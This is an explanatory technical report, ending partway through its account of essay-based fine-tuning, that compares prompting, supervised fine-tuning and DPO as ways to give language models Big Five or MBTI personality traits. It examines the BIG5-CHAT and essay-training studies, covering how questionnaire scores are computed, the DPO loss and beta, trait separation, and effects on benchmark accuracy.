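# Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization as ways to give a language model a personality trait

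## What is being compared, and how a trait is measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution, which it computes from the text so far using its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Models vary in manner, from effusive to curt, and a single model can often switch if a user asks it to. Researchers describe this manner in the vocabulary psychologists use for people, and they can change it in two ways. Persona prompting adds a request for a trait, or examples of it, to the text the model reads, and leaves the weights unchanged. Training changes the weights so that the trait becomes more probable in whatever the model writes. The experiments compared here use two kinds of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

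A trait here is only a pattern in a model's outputs. This is why Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) call a model's personality "synthetic" in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*.

### The traits

Most of the experiments use the Big Five, which describes human personality by five broad traits. *Who is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines openness as willingness to try new things, creativity, and a taste for art and unusual ideas. It defines conscientiousness as being organised, responsible and dependable, and extraversion as being outgoing and drawing energy from company. In the same definitions, agreeableness is compassion and cooperativeness, and neuroticism is proneness to anxiety, anger and depression. Each trait is a scale with two ends. For example, a person low in agreeableness is antagonistic, and a person low in neuroticism is emotionally steady.

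One later experiment, from *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the Thinking/Feeling scale of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI). Thinking means deciding by logic and consistency, and Feeling means deciding by personal values and regard for other people. The experiment measures the trait with 46 items and reports the percentage of Feeling choices, so its results are not on the 1-to-5 scale described next.

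### From questionnaire to score

Psychologists usually measure the Big Five by asking people about themselves. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...". People rate each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Ten statements measure openness, nine each measure conscientiousness and agreeableness, and eight each measure extraversion and neuroticism. The other common test, the IPIP-NEO, is longer. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses the full 300-item form, which has 60 items per trait. Several studies of language models use psychologist John Johnson's 120-item version.

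To give such a test to a model, an experimenter adds an instruction and an answer scale to each statement. One prompt from Serapio-García and colleagues contains a short biography for the model to adopt, the statement "I value cooperation over competition", and a request to rate from 1 to 5 how accurately the statement describes the respondent. They then take the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Each item goes in a separate prompt so that one answer can't influence the next.

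Other experimenters let the model write its answer and pick the rating out of the text, which is closer to ordinary use but messier. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) split its 120 items into six groups of 20 because, when sent all of them in one request, a DeepSeek model returned only about 50 answers and ChatGPT at most 101. Some models answer a personality question with a stock reminder that they are an AI. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) avoided most of these refusals by adding "Answer as if you were a person" to the prompt, though Llama 2 still declined two items. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) left about 6 to 10% of the answers out of the scores because the model did not follow the required format.

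Some statements describe the low end of their trait, so agreeing with them has to lower the trait score. For example, item 12 of the BFI, which measures agreeableness, is "Starts quarrels with others". The score for such an item is 6 minus the answer, so a 1 becomes a 5, according to the University of Salford's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page. If a model strongly agrees that it starts quarrels, it answers 5, and the item adds 6 − 5 = 1 to its agreeableness total.

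Suppose a model playing a disagreeable person answers 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1 to the five agreeableness items about being helpful, forgiving, trusting, considerate and cooperative. It answers 5, 5, 4 and 5 to the four reversed items, about finding fault, starting quarrels, being cold and being rude. Flipping these gives 1, 1, 2 and 1. The nine values sum to 12, so their mean is 1.3, which is very disagreeable. Huang and colleagues average in this way, which keeps every trait score between 1 and 5 however many items the trait has. If the experimenter forgot to flip the reversed items, the mean would be 2.9 and the model would look neutral.

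Reversed items also guard against a model that agrees with everything. If it answers 5 to all nine agreeableness items, it scores only 3.2. Reversed items don't help with a model that answers 3 to every item. It scores 3.0 on every trait, which looks the same in a table of results as a middling personality measured from considered answers.

The direction of the answer scale also needs checking. Rajput and colleagues test with three wordings, and in one of them 1 means "Very much like me" and 5 means "Not like me at all". On that scale, a quarrelsome model would answer 1 to item 12, which is already its correct agreeableness score. The items about being helpful and forgiving need flipping instead.

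A correctly computed score may still be a poor measure of a trait. Serapio-García and colleagues distinguish between a test's reliability and its validity. A test is reliable if its measurements are consistent, for instance if a respondent's answers to the agreeableness items all indicate a similar level of agreeableness. It is valid if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. If a model rates itself as kind on all nine items but writes unkind replies in other tasks, the measurement is reliable, but it is still wrong to conclude that the model behaves agreeably. Most comparisons between prompting and training rely on questionnaire scores, so this problem is relevant to many of the results below.

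### Three ways to get a disagreeable reply

*BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a collection of 100,000 one-turn dialogues in which the same message has one reply showing a high level of a trait and another showing a low level. In one example, Sharif tells Karis that he is glad he could help with a tough spot and asks how Karis is feeling. The high-agreeableness reply is grateful throughout and includes the line "Your kindness and support mean the world to me." The low-agreeableness reply begins "Save it, Sharif. I don't need your sympathy or your help."

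To prompt a model for low agreeableness, the experimenter places the sentence "You are a person with low agreeableness" before Sharif's message. The model writes its own answer, so neither of the two written replies is needed. The method relies on what the model has already learned about how people with low agreeableness talk. To prompt for high agreeableness, the experimenter changes "low" to "high". Li and colleagues also test a version that replaces the description with ten replies from the collection that show the target level.

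An SFT example consists of an input and a reply to imitate. Here the input is the sentence "You are a person with the following Big Five personality trait: agreeableness - low" followed by Sharif's message, and the reply is the one that begins "Save it, Sharif." The example doesn't include the grateful reply. Training computes the probability the model assigns to the reply in the example and adjusts the weights to increase it.

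A DPO example has the same input and both replies. To train low agreeableness, the experimenter labels the hostile reply "chosen" and the grateful one "rejected", and for high agreeableness swaps the labels. Training then makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The "preference" in the method's name originally referred to people comparing two answers and saying which they liked better. Here the experimenter assigns the labels according to the target trait, even if nobody prefers the chosen reply.

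Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both train with low-rank adaptation, the method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights, adds low-rank matrices to the network's layers, and trains only those matrices, which contain far fewer numbers than the original weights.

### The two losses

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the examples call for. The loss for SFT is

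$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights under training, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the reply to imitate, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of examples. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the whole reply $y$ given $x$. A reply is a string of tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. The loss is zero only if every token has probability 1. SFT therefore pushes the model towards every feature of the reply, including its length and the name Sharif as well as its hostility.

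DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, compares the model under training with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The chosen reply is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"), and each has a log-ratio, the change in its log-probability from the reference model to the model under training:

$$\Delta_w = \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x), \qquad \Delta_l = \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

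The loss for one pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

and training lowers the average of this over all the pairs. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model as it was before this training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the experimenter sets in advance. A log-ratio is 0 when nothing has changed, positive when a reply has become more probable, and negative when it has become less so.

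The formula comes out of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, one first trains a separate model of the reward $r(x,y)$, a score for how good a reply is. One then trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting away from the reference model (the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are). Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem:

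$$\log\pi_r(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The best model $\pi_r$ shifts the reference model's probabilities towards replies with high reward. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and calculating it takes a lot of computation. Solving for the reward shows that $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the reply's probability under $\pi_r$ to its probability under the reference model, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. In the Bradley–Terry model of choice, the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both rewards are for the same input, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The resulting probability depends only on the language model and its reference, and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for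 drifting is still implicit in the use of the reference model.

For personality work, the important difference from SFT is that DPO also trains against a rejected reply. The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training moves the weights, has one term that raises the likelihood of the chosen reply and another that lowers the likelihood of the rejected one. Whatever the two replies share, such as being an answer to Sharif about a favour, is pushed up and down at once and should roughly cancel, so training should act mostly on the difference in agreeableness. The drawback is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen reply becomes less probable, provided that the rejected reply's probability falls faster.

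### What beta does

Partway through training, the log-ratio of one pair's chosen reply might have risen by 2, so the model now gives that reply about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. If the log-ratio of the rejected reply has fallen by 3, that reply is about a twentieth as probable as it was. The gap between the log-ratios is 2 − (−3) = 5. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.47, with $\beta = 0.1$, and $-\log\sigma(5)$, or about 0.007, with $\beta = 1$.

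| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before any training (gap 0) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss at a gap of 5 | 0.47 | 0.007 |
| Strength of the push at a gap of 5, relative to the start | 76% | 1.3% |
| Gap at which the loss reaches 0.007 | about 50 | about 5 |

The third row comes from the gradient, where Rafailov and colleagues find that each pair has a weight of $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$. At the higher beta, this pair's weight has fallen almost to zero, while at the lower beta it is still three quarters of its initial value. A high beta therefore lets the loss approach zero after a much smaller change in the model. This fits the role of beta in the older method, where it multiplied the penalty for drifting.

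The difference matters because the two main DPO experiments in this report use these two values, with Li and colleagues setting beta to 0.1 and Liu and colleagues setting it to 1.0. Data, model size and length of training also affect how far a model moves, so beta alone doesn't determine which experiment changed its models more. But "trained with DPO" is a loose description of how strongly training pushed a model to change, and a weak effect at $\beta = 1$ would be poor evidence that DPO in general is weak.

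### Trait separation, and what the prompt contributes

A single score shows little about a method, since many models are agreeable without any intervention. A better measure is trait separation, the mean questionnaire score when the high level is the target minus the mean when the low level is. On a 1-to-5 scale it can't exceed 4. For example, when Li and colleagues use prompting alone to give Llama-3-70B-Instruct high and then low agreeableness, the BFI means are 4.9 and 1.5. The separation is 3.4, so any other method could improve on it by at most 0.6. Separation doesn't show where on the scale the scores lie, since means of 5.0 and 2.0 give the same result as means of 4.0 and 1.0. It also doesn't show whether the method could produce a 3 on request.

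Studies also differ in what the trained model reads during the test. Li and colleagues train a trait-conditioned model on inputs that name the trait and its level, and they keep such a line in the prompt when they give the questionnaire. Liu and colleagues train separate single-trait variants towards Thinking and towards Feeling. Their training inputs contain an ordinary instruction that doesn't mention personality, and the models take the questionnaire with no personality prompt.

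The two designs teach the model different things. If every disagreeable training reply follows the words "agreeableness - low", the model can lower its loss by learning a better response to those words, and we can't predict how it will behave without them. If the input never mentions the trait, the model can lower its loss only by changing how it replies in general. So only a single-trait variant, tested without a prompt, shows what training does by itself. A trait-conditioned model shows what training adds to a prompt, so it is fairest to compare it with the untrained model given the same prompt. Li and colleagues come close to this comparison, but they prompt the untrained model with "You are a person with low agreeableness" and the trained models with the slightly different line from the training data. Rajput and colleagues also state the wanted profile in the test prompt after fine-tuning,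 so their scores reflect prompt and training together.

### Four meanings of "stable"

The claim that training gives a model a more stable trait than prompting can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The narrowest kind of stability is across repeated runs of the same questionnaire. A model that draws its tokens at random may answer differently each time. Li and colleagues run each test five times at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token) and report the standard deviation of the scores. Experimenters who always take the most probable token remove this variation, so a small spread in their results would not be evidence about the trait.

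A trait may also persist or disappear when the experimenter rewords the questions. If the model's answers change when "agree" is replaced with "very accurate", or numbers with letters, they depend partly on the format. Rajput and colleagues check for this with their three wordings, while Serapio-García and colleagues use 1,250 combinations of biography and instruction for each test.

Stability over the turns of a conversation has to be measured separately, because a model may sound disagreeable in its first reply but drift back to its usual politeness by the thirtieth. A questionnaire that puts each item in a fresh prompt can't detect this drift. Neither can an experiment that repeats the persona instruction before each turn, as Liu and colleagues do in their interactive tasks, because the instruction is always recent.

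The last measure is stability under contrary instructions. The experimenter takes a model trained towards one end of a trait and prompts it to show the other end. The residual share is the part of the training effect that remains when the trained and untrained models are compared under the same opposing prompt. This test suits single-trait variants much better than trait-conditioned models. A trait-conditioned model that learned to be rude after "agreeableness - low" and kind after "agreeableness - high" should turn kind when given the second line, so a switch to kindness means its training worked.

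## The BIG5-CHAT comparison of prompting, SFT and DPO

Li and colleagues tried all three methods on both the 8-billion-parameter (8B) and 70-billion-parameter (70B) versions of Meta's Llama-3-Instruct, and scored the results on the same two questionnaires. In the abstract of their paper, presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they conclude that training outperforms prompting. Whether their results support this depends on which prompt they compare training with, and on how much of the trained models' scores comes from the trait prompt that those models were also given.

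### Making the dialogues

Researchers had often prompted for extraversion with lines such as "You are the life of the party". Li and colleagues object that language models don't attend parties, and that the line contains little about how extraverts write. They wanted examples based on text by people with known personality scores. One collection, PsychGenerator, has 846,304 Facebook posts with their authors' Big Five scores, but the posts aren't replies in a conversation. Another, SODA, has everyday conversations in many settings, but GPT-3.5 wrote them and they have no personality labels.

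To combine the two, they first sorted the posts by the author's score on each trait and split them into thirds. The top third became the "high" examples and the bottom third the "low" ones, so the data have no medium-level examples. They then fine-tuned five copies of the 8B model, one per trait, to finish a post from its first five words when given the trait and level. These copies are called expert generators. An expert working alone produces fragments like "rusted root at the lilac festival", which don't work as replies in a conversation, so they used the experts only to influence the 70B model while it wrote replies to lines from SODA.

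Before a language model picks a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Li and colleagues add the two models' logits:

$$z_t^{\text{combined}} = z_t^{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_t^{\text{expert}}$$

Here $z_t^{\text{base}}$ are the 70B model's logits at position $t$ in the reply, and $z_t^{\text{expert}}$ are the expert's. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the expert influences the combined logits. BIG5-CHAT set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and chose the token with the highest combined logit at each position.

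Suppose the reply so far is "Thanks, Sharif. I owe you", and the candidates for the next word are "one" and "nothing". The 70B model gives them logits of 5 and 3, and the low-agreeableness expert gives them 1 and 6. The combined logits are 5.5 and 6, so the reply continues with "nothing" instead of "one", the word it would have continued with without the expert.

The paper's description of this step differs slightly from its formula. Li and colleagues describe adding the scaled *difference* between the expert's logits and the base model's. With $\gamma = 0.5$, that would weight the two models equally, whereas the formula gives the base model twice the weight of the expert. If the expert's logits for the two words were 1 and 4, the formula would produce "one" and the described method would produce "nothing". The discrepancy affects how strongly personality shows in the data, but not the comparison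 between methods, which all draw on the same dialogues.

BIG5-CHAT applies the procedure to 10,000 SODA scenarios. For each one, it keeps the first speaker's line and generates ten replies, a high and a low one for each of the five traits, which makes 100,000 dialogues. The high replies average 57 tokens and the low ones 54. The similar lengths are useful for DPO, because the model could have learned a large difference in length along with the trait.

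Li and colleagues call the data "human-grounded", but no human wrote any of the replies, and human writing affects them only through the experts. To check whether the experts had learned anything about personality, the researchers trained a classifier, a smaller model that predicts trait levels from text, on the same Facebook collection. It labelled 93.8% of held-out real posts correctly. When given the first five words of a post to complete, the experts produced text in which the classifier detected the intended level 80.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Most of this gap closed when GPT-4o-mini could write a new post on the same topic instead of continuing someone else's opening, which raised its figure to 78.5%.

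Two graduate students also compared 200 replies from the collection with replies that the 70B model wrote from a trait prompt, without an expert. They found the collection's reply more expressive of the trait in 50.3% of cases and less expressive in 10.0%, and called the rest a draw. So using the experts generally made the replies more expressive than prompting the 70B model alone. The students rated only the training data, not the output of any model trained on it.

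For both SFT and DPO, training was one pass through the data at the same learning rate.

### The questionnaire scores

Each cell below shows how the trait separation arises, with means averaged over the five traits. The instruction prompt is the single sentence "You are a person with low agreeableness", with the trait and level changed as needed.

| Model and test | Instruction prompt | SFT | DPO |
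|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BFI | 4.7 − 2.0 = 2.7 | 4.8 − 2.0 = 2.8 | 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0 |
| 70B, BFI | 5.0 − 1.6 = 3.4 | 5.0 − 1.3 = 3.7 | 5.0 − 1.4 = 3.6 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | 4.5 − 2.1 = 2.4 | 4.4 − 2.0 = 2.4 | 4.7 − 2.3 = 2.4 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | 4.9 − 1.4 = 3.5 | 4.9 − 1.2 = 3.7 | 4.9 − 1.2 = 3.7 |

On the larger model, training increases the separation by 0.2 or 0.3, and all of the increase comes from the low levels. The high scores had almost no room to rise, since one sentence of prompting already takes them to 5.0 or 4.9. A nine-item scale drops by about 0.3 when three answers move down one step.

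The gain also varies by trait. For low openness on the BFI, the 70B model scored 1.8 with the prompt and a clearly better 1.2 after SFT. For low agreeableness, it scored 1.5 with the prompt, 1.6 after SFT and 1.8 after DPO, so training made the model slightly less disagreeable than the prompt did.

The 8B model's results are more mixed. Across the ten low-level scores (five traits on two tests), SFT scored lower than prompting on four, higher on four, and the same on two. Training made the model much better at being disagreeable (its BFI agreeableness score fell from 2.4 with prompting to 1.2 with SFT and 1.0 with DPO) but worse at being introverted (its extraversion score rose from 1.9 with prompting to 2.7 with SFT and 2.5 with DPO).

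The oddest result is for neuroticism. On the IPIP-NEO, the 8B model trained with DPO scored 3.8 when the target was high neuroticism and 3.7 when it was low. The untouched model, with no personality instruction, scored 3.0, so the DPO model appeared more neurotic than the untouched one even when asked to be low in neuroticism. Yet on the BFI, the DPO model scored 1.1 for the low target, which is close to the minimum. The two scores can't both be good measures of how neurotic the model is. Li and colleagues describe the trends as consistent across the two tests, which isn't true here.

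DPO's complete failure on neuroticism also explains the three-way tie on the 8B IPIP-NEO. DPO was the strongest method on most traits, and when we average the four traits other than neuroticism, the separation is 3.0 for DPO, 2.6 for the prompt and 2.4 for SFT.

### The trained models read the trait's name too

The trained models are trait-conditioned, meaning that a line in the prompt names the trait, so the 70B model's separation of 3.7 after SFT comes from both the training and that line. The untrained model reached 3.4 with much the same information, so the experiment measures the extra 0.3 that training adds.

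Even that difference mixes the effect of training with any effect of wording, because the trained models' line is worded slightly differently from the untrained model's. Li and colleagues state in an appendix that the two lines are identical, but the versions they print are not. To isolate the effect of training, they would need to give the untrained model the trained models' line as well. The wording could matter, since other prompts in the same experiment move the scores by more than 0.3.

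In one set of tests on the 70B models, Li and colleagues replaced the trait's name with ten replies from the collection that showed the target level. The untrained model's separation on the BFI was then only 1.9, compared with 2.1 after SFT and 2.2 after DPO. On the IPIP-NEO, the corresponding figures were 1.4, 1.8 and 1.6.

Removing the trait's name reduced separation on the BFI by 1.6 points for the SFT model and 1.5 points for the untrained model. The trained models depended on the name about as much as the untrained one did. This is expected of trait-conditioned models, but it casts some doubt on the suggestion by Li and colleagues that trained models can internalize traits more robustly than prompted ones, since a model that had internalized disagreeableness wouldn't need to read the word.

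Ten examples work much less well than a one-sentence instruction. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is a lack of explicit training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the trained models also did badly with examples. The examples may also not make clear which trait they illustrate. In the low-extraversion reply to Sharif, the speaker feels drained, wants to go back to their room, and doesn't want to be a burden. A reader could easily take this for high neuroticism. GPT-4o's separation on the BFI was also smaller with examples (1.2) than with the instruction prompt (3.4). The untrained 8B model gave no usable answers when prompted with ten dialogues.

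### Longer prompts

The instruction prompt contains only the name of the trait and its level. In an appendix, Li and colleagues test three prompts that describe the trait. The first, which they call the keyword prompt, is a list of adjectives, including "unfriendly, introverted, silent, timid" for low extraversion. The second is a 50-word paragraph, written by GPT-4o, about how a person with the trait behaves. The third, the "MPI" prompt, comes from earlier work on inducing personality in GPT models. The next table shows trait separation, with the highest value in each row in bold.

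| Model and test | Instruction | Keywords | GPT-4o paragraph | MPI prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BFI | 2.7 | 2.8 | **3.3** | **3.3** | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 70B, BFI | 3.4 | **4.0** | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | 2.4 | **3.2** | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | 3.5 | **3.7** | 3.3 | **3.7** | **3.7** | **3.7** |

In every row, the best prompt does at least as well as the better of the two training methods. On the 70B model, the keyword prompt, a list of adjectives, gives BFI means of 5.0 and 1.0, the largest separation the scale allows. For the 8B model on the IPIP-NEO, training added nothing to the instruction prompt, but the same list of adjectives adds 0.8. Li and colleagues write that the longer prompts approach the performance of training, which understates how well those prompts do.

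They leave these prompts out of their main comparison because many of the words also occur in the questionnaires, so a model could score high on "nervous" simply because it has just read that it is nervous. This is a reasonable worry, but their own results suggest it isn't the full story. They mark in bold each keyword that occurs in a questionnaire, and the list for low agreeableness has no bold words. It still brought the 70B model down to 1.1 on both tests, while on the BFI the instruction prompt and the two training methods scored between 1.5 and 1.8. Some indirect overlap remains, since the list has "unkind" and the questionnaires have "kind". (The 8B model responded to that list in a baffling way, with 1.0 on the IPIP-NEO and 3.1 on the BFI.)

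Distrusting the longer prompts' scores isn't evidence that training works better. Without those scores, the only comparison left is with the one-sentence prompt, which is about the least effort anyone could make. Even that is sometimes enough, since GPT-4o-mini, with only the instruction prompt and no training, had a separation of 3.7 on the BFI, the same as the 70B model after SFT.

The wording of the prompt matters more than the choice between prompting and training, at least on the BFI with the 70B model. Switching from the instruction prompt to the keyword prompt lowers the mean score for low trait levels from 1.6 to 1.0, while switching from the instruction prompt to SFT lowers it to 1.3. Li and colleagues took the prompt wordings from earlier papers or from GPT-4o and didn't optimize them, so better prompts may exist. They also didn't test whether giving the longer prompts to the trained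 models would make the scores more extreme.

### Spread over repeated runs

The results do not show that training makes a trait steadier. Li and colleagues ran each questionnaire five times. For the 70B model, the standard deviations for individual traits are between 0.0 and 0.1 with the instruction prompt and between 0.0 and 0.2 with SFT and DPO. For the 8B model, the standard deviations are larger with all three methods, and the largest, 0.5, is for low extraversion after SFT.

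Small spreads near the end of a scale aren't very informative. A model with a mean of 5.0 has given the highest answer to nearly every item, so its answers have almost no room to rise. The spread also leaves out the variation one would most like to measure, because the repeats used only one wording of the questions for each method and didn't include retraining the model from the start.

### Trait correlations and written replies

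The methods can be compared on whether their trait scores correlate as they do in people, as well as on how extreme the scores are. In the human data that Li and colleagues use, about 619,000 responses to the IPIP-NEO, most traits correlate positively with each other and neuroticism correlates negatively with the rest. Conscientious people, for instance, tend to be somewhat more agreeable and less anxious than average. A method that induced conscientiousness without raising agreeableness or lowering neuroticism would produce an unusual personality.

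BIG5-CHAT puts the correlations between the five traits in a 5-by-5 table for people and another for each method. It measures the distance between two tables by squaring the difference in each cell, adding the squares and taking the square root, so a perfect match would be zero. The distance from the human table was 2.10 for prompting, 2.06 for DPO and 1.55 for SFT.

Dividing these distances by √20 gives a typical error per correlation, since the diagonal of the table is always 1 and only the other 20 cells can differ. This error is about 0.47 for prompting, 0.46 for DPO and 0.35 for SFT. If the human correlation between two traits were 0.3, prompting might typically produce about 0.8 or −0.2. SFT is better but still not close to the human pattern, and Li and colleagues note that neuroticism fits that pattern less well than the other traits do.

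According to the abstract, training in general produces more human-like correlations, but DPO does about as well as prompting on this measure. SFT's lead also calls for some caution, because the models' correlations come from the same runs as the questionnaire scores. Those runs always targeted an extreme level of one trait, while most people in the human sample are presumably nearer the middle. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for the distances.

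Li and colleagues also tested the models' writing. They had the models reply to SODA scenarios that weren't in the training data, then used their classifier to check whether each reply showed the intended trait level. DPO did significantly better than SFT and prompting, which were about equal.

This result is the paper's best evidence for an advantage of training, because it concerns conversation, where a list of adjectives from a questionnaire wouldn't obviously help. It is also consistent with DPO's focus on the difference between the two replies, since a classifier that looks for signs of high or low agreeableness should respond to that difference.

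But the classifier isn't neutral, because it learned from the same Facebook posts as the experts, and the experts shaped the replies that DPO trained on. If those posts contain some quirk that goes with low agreeableness among young Facebook users (their median age is 22), the classifier would score a model higher for picking it up, which a prompted model had no chance to do. It's also unclear how well the classifier works on other kinds of text. Li and colleagues tried to check this with a set of student essays, but adding essays to the training data brought no improvement, and a classifier trained on the essays alone was right only 50 to 60% of the time. They attribute this to the essays being long and introspective. SODA replies are short, but they aren't Facebook posts.

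The comparison also leaves out the longer prompts. DPO might have a smaller lead over the GPT-4o paragraph than over the single-sentence instruction, as it did on the questionnaires.

### Accuracy on other tasks

The three methods differ most in how they affect the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues tested their models on eight benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers, grouped into five areas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 70B model when the target was a high trait level, averaged over the five traits. "Untouched" is the original model with no personality prompt, and "prompt" is the one-sentence instruction. The last row is the average of the four areas other than commonsense.

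| Area | Untouched | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 46.6 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 50.8 | 63.6 | 52.7 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 58.6 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 53.6 |
| Commonsense | 53.7 | 58.0 | 79.4 | 53.0 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 54.0 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 39.5 |
| Average | 54.5 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| Average without commonsense | 54.8 | 47.6 | 55.3 | 47.2 |

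SFT raised the model's overall average on the reasoning benchmarks by almost six points, but nearly all of the gain comes from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with five options each. The original 70B model scored 27.0% on it, where guessing would give 20%, and the SFT models averaged 77.4%. The 70B model probably didn't lack the knowledge, since the original 8B model scored 51.8% on the same questions. More likely, it was failing to give its answers in the form the test required, and SFT fixed this.

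Without the commonsense area, accuracy stays about the same under SFT and falls by around seven points under both prompting and DPO. SFT therefore still has a real advantage over prompting, and this is a better argument for training than the questionnaire scores. The accuracy difference matters more than a difference of 0.3 on the BFI to someone who wants an agreeable assistant that can still do arithmetic.

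For some traits, the losses are far larger than the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the unmodified 70B model answered 80.6% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.0% with a prompt for high neuroticism and 15.2% after DPO for the same trait, but only to 76.0% after SFT. DPO for high agreeableness cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 74.5% to 34.3%. A realistic portrayal of anxiety might explain the neuroticism results, but a realistic portrayal of agreeableness wouldn't explain the MMLU result, because agreeable people don't lose most of their knowledge. The model may have been chatting instead of choosing an answer, but someone would have to read the transcripts to find out.

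On the 70B model, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism go with better scores, and Li and colleagues see a parallel with some studies of humans that found the same. The 8B model doesn't fit this pattern for neuroticism. Its DPO version averaged 42.4% when the target was high neuroticism and 23.4% when it was low.

SFT's advantage also disappears with the 8B model. The untouched model averaged 43.9% over a somewhat larger set of benchmarks. For high trait levels, prompting reduced this to 33.7%, SFT to 35.7% and DPO to 38.3%. For low levels the order reversed, with 36.4% for prompting, 32.3% for SFT and 31.6% for DPO. On GSM8K, SFT for high trait levels cut accuracy from 64.7% to 14.5%, while DPO raised it slightly, to 70.6%. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 60.4% to 27.3%, while SFT hardly changed it.

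The source of the dialogues may explain the difference between the two models. The 70B model wrote them itself, with an expert's influence, so SFT trained it on text close to its own and perhaps didn't have to change it much. The 8B model was trained on the same replies, which another model had written. DPO would change either model more, since it also makes the rejected replies less likely, and the 70B model had written those too. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

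*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* also reports a trade-off between personality and accuracy. It compares prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a network's internal values while it runs. The closest match to the target traits came with worse performance on other tasks.

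## Training on personal essays: steadier answers but inaccurate profiles

Li and colleagues trained their models on short replies that a model had written. Rajput and colleagues, in work presented at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference in May 2026, trained on essays by real people and targeted all five traits at once. They conclude that fine-tuning makes questionnaire answers steadier, but that the models still can't reproduce a full personality profile. Their evidence that the profiles are inaccurate is much better than their evidence that the answers are steadier.

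### From essays to training examples

According to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), students on introductory psychology courses at two Texas universities, most in their first year, wrote the essays by recording their thoughts as they came, then filled in a personality questionnaire. The collection has 2,467 essays, averaging about 770 words. Each essay is labeled high or low on each of the five traits, so there are 32 possible profiles.

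These labels are coarse because they split the students almost in half on every trait (for extraversion, 1,276 high and 1,191 low). A student slightly more outgoing than average gets the same label as the most outgoing student. BIG5-CHAT left out writers whose scores fell in the middle third, so its examples should show clearer differences.

Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned five models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In an SFT example, the input asks for an essay by a person who is "positive" or "negative" in each trait, and the text to imitate is a student's essay with those labels. OpenAI's moderation rules excluded about 300 essays. Rajput and colleagues set others aside for validation and testing, which left 1,652 for training. In another version of the data, the input also contains about half of the questionnaire's items, with answers that fit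 the profile. Rajput and colleagues hoped this would teach a model to connect essays with questionnaire answers.

DPO also needs a rejected essay for each chosen one. No student had written a second essay in a different character, so Rajput and colleagues used other students' essays as the rejected ones. For each chosen essay, they drew three at random from students whose profile differed in at least one trait, which gave 5,577 training pairs. If they had drawn only from students with the opposite label on every trait, the model would never have had to tell apart two people who differ only in, say, conscientiousness. If all 32 profiles were equally common, the students in a pair would differ on about 2.6 traits on average.

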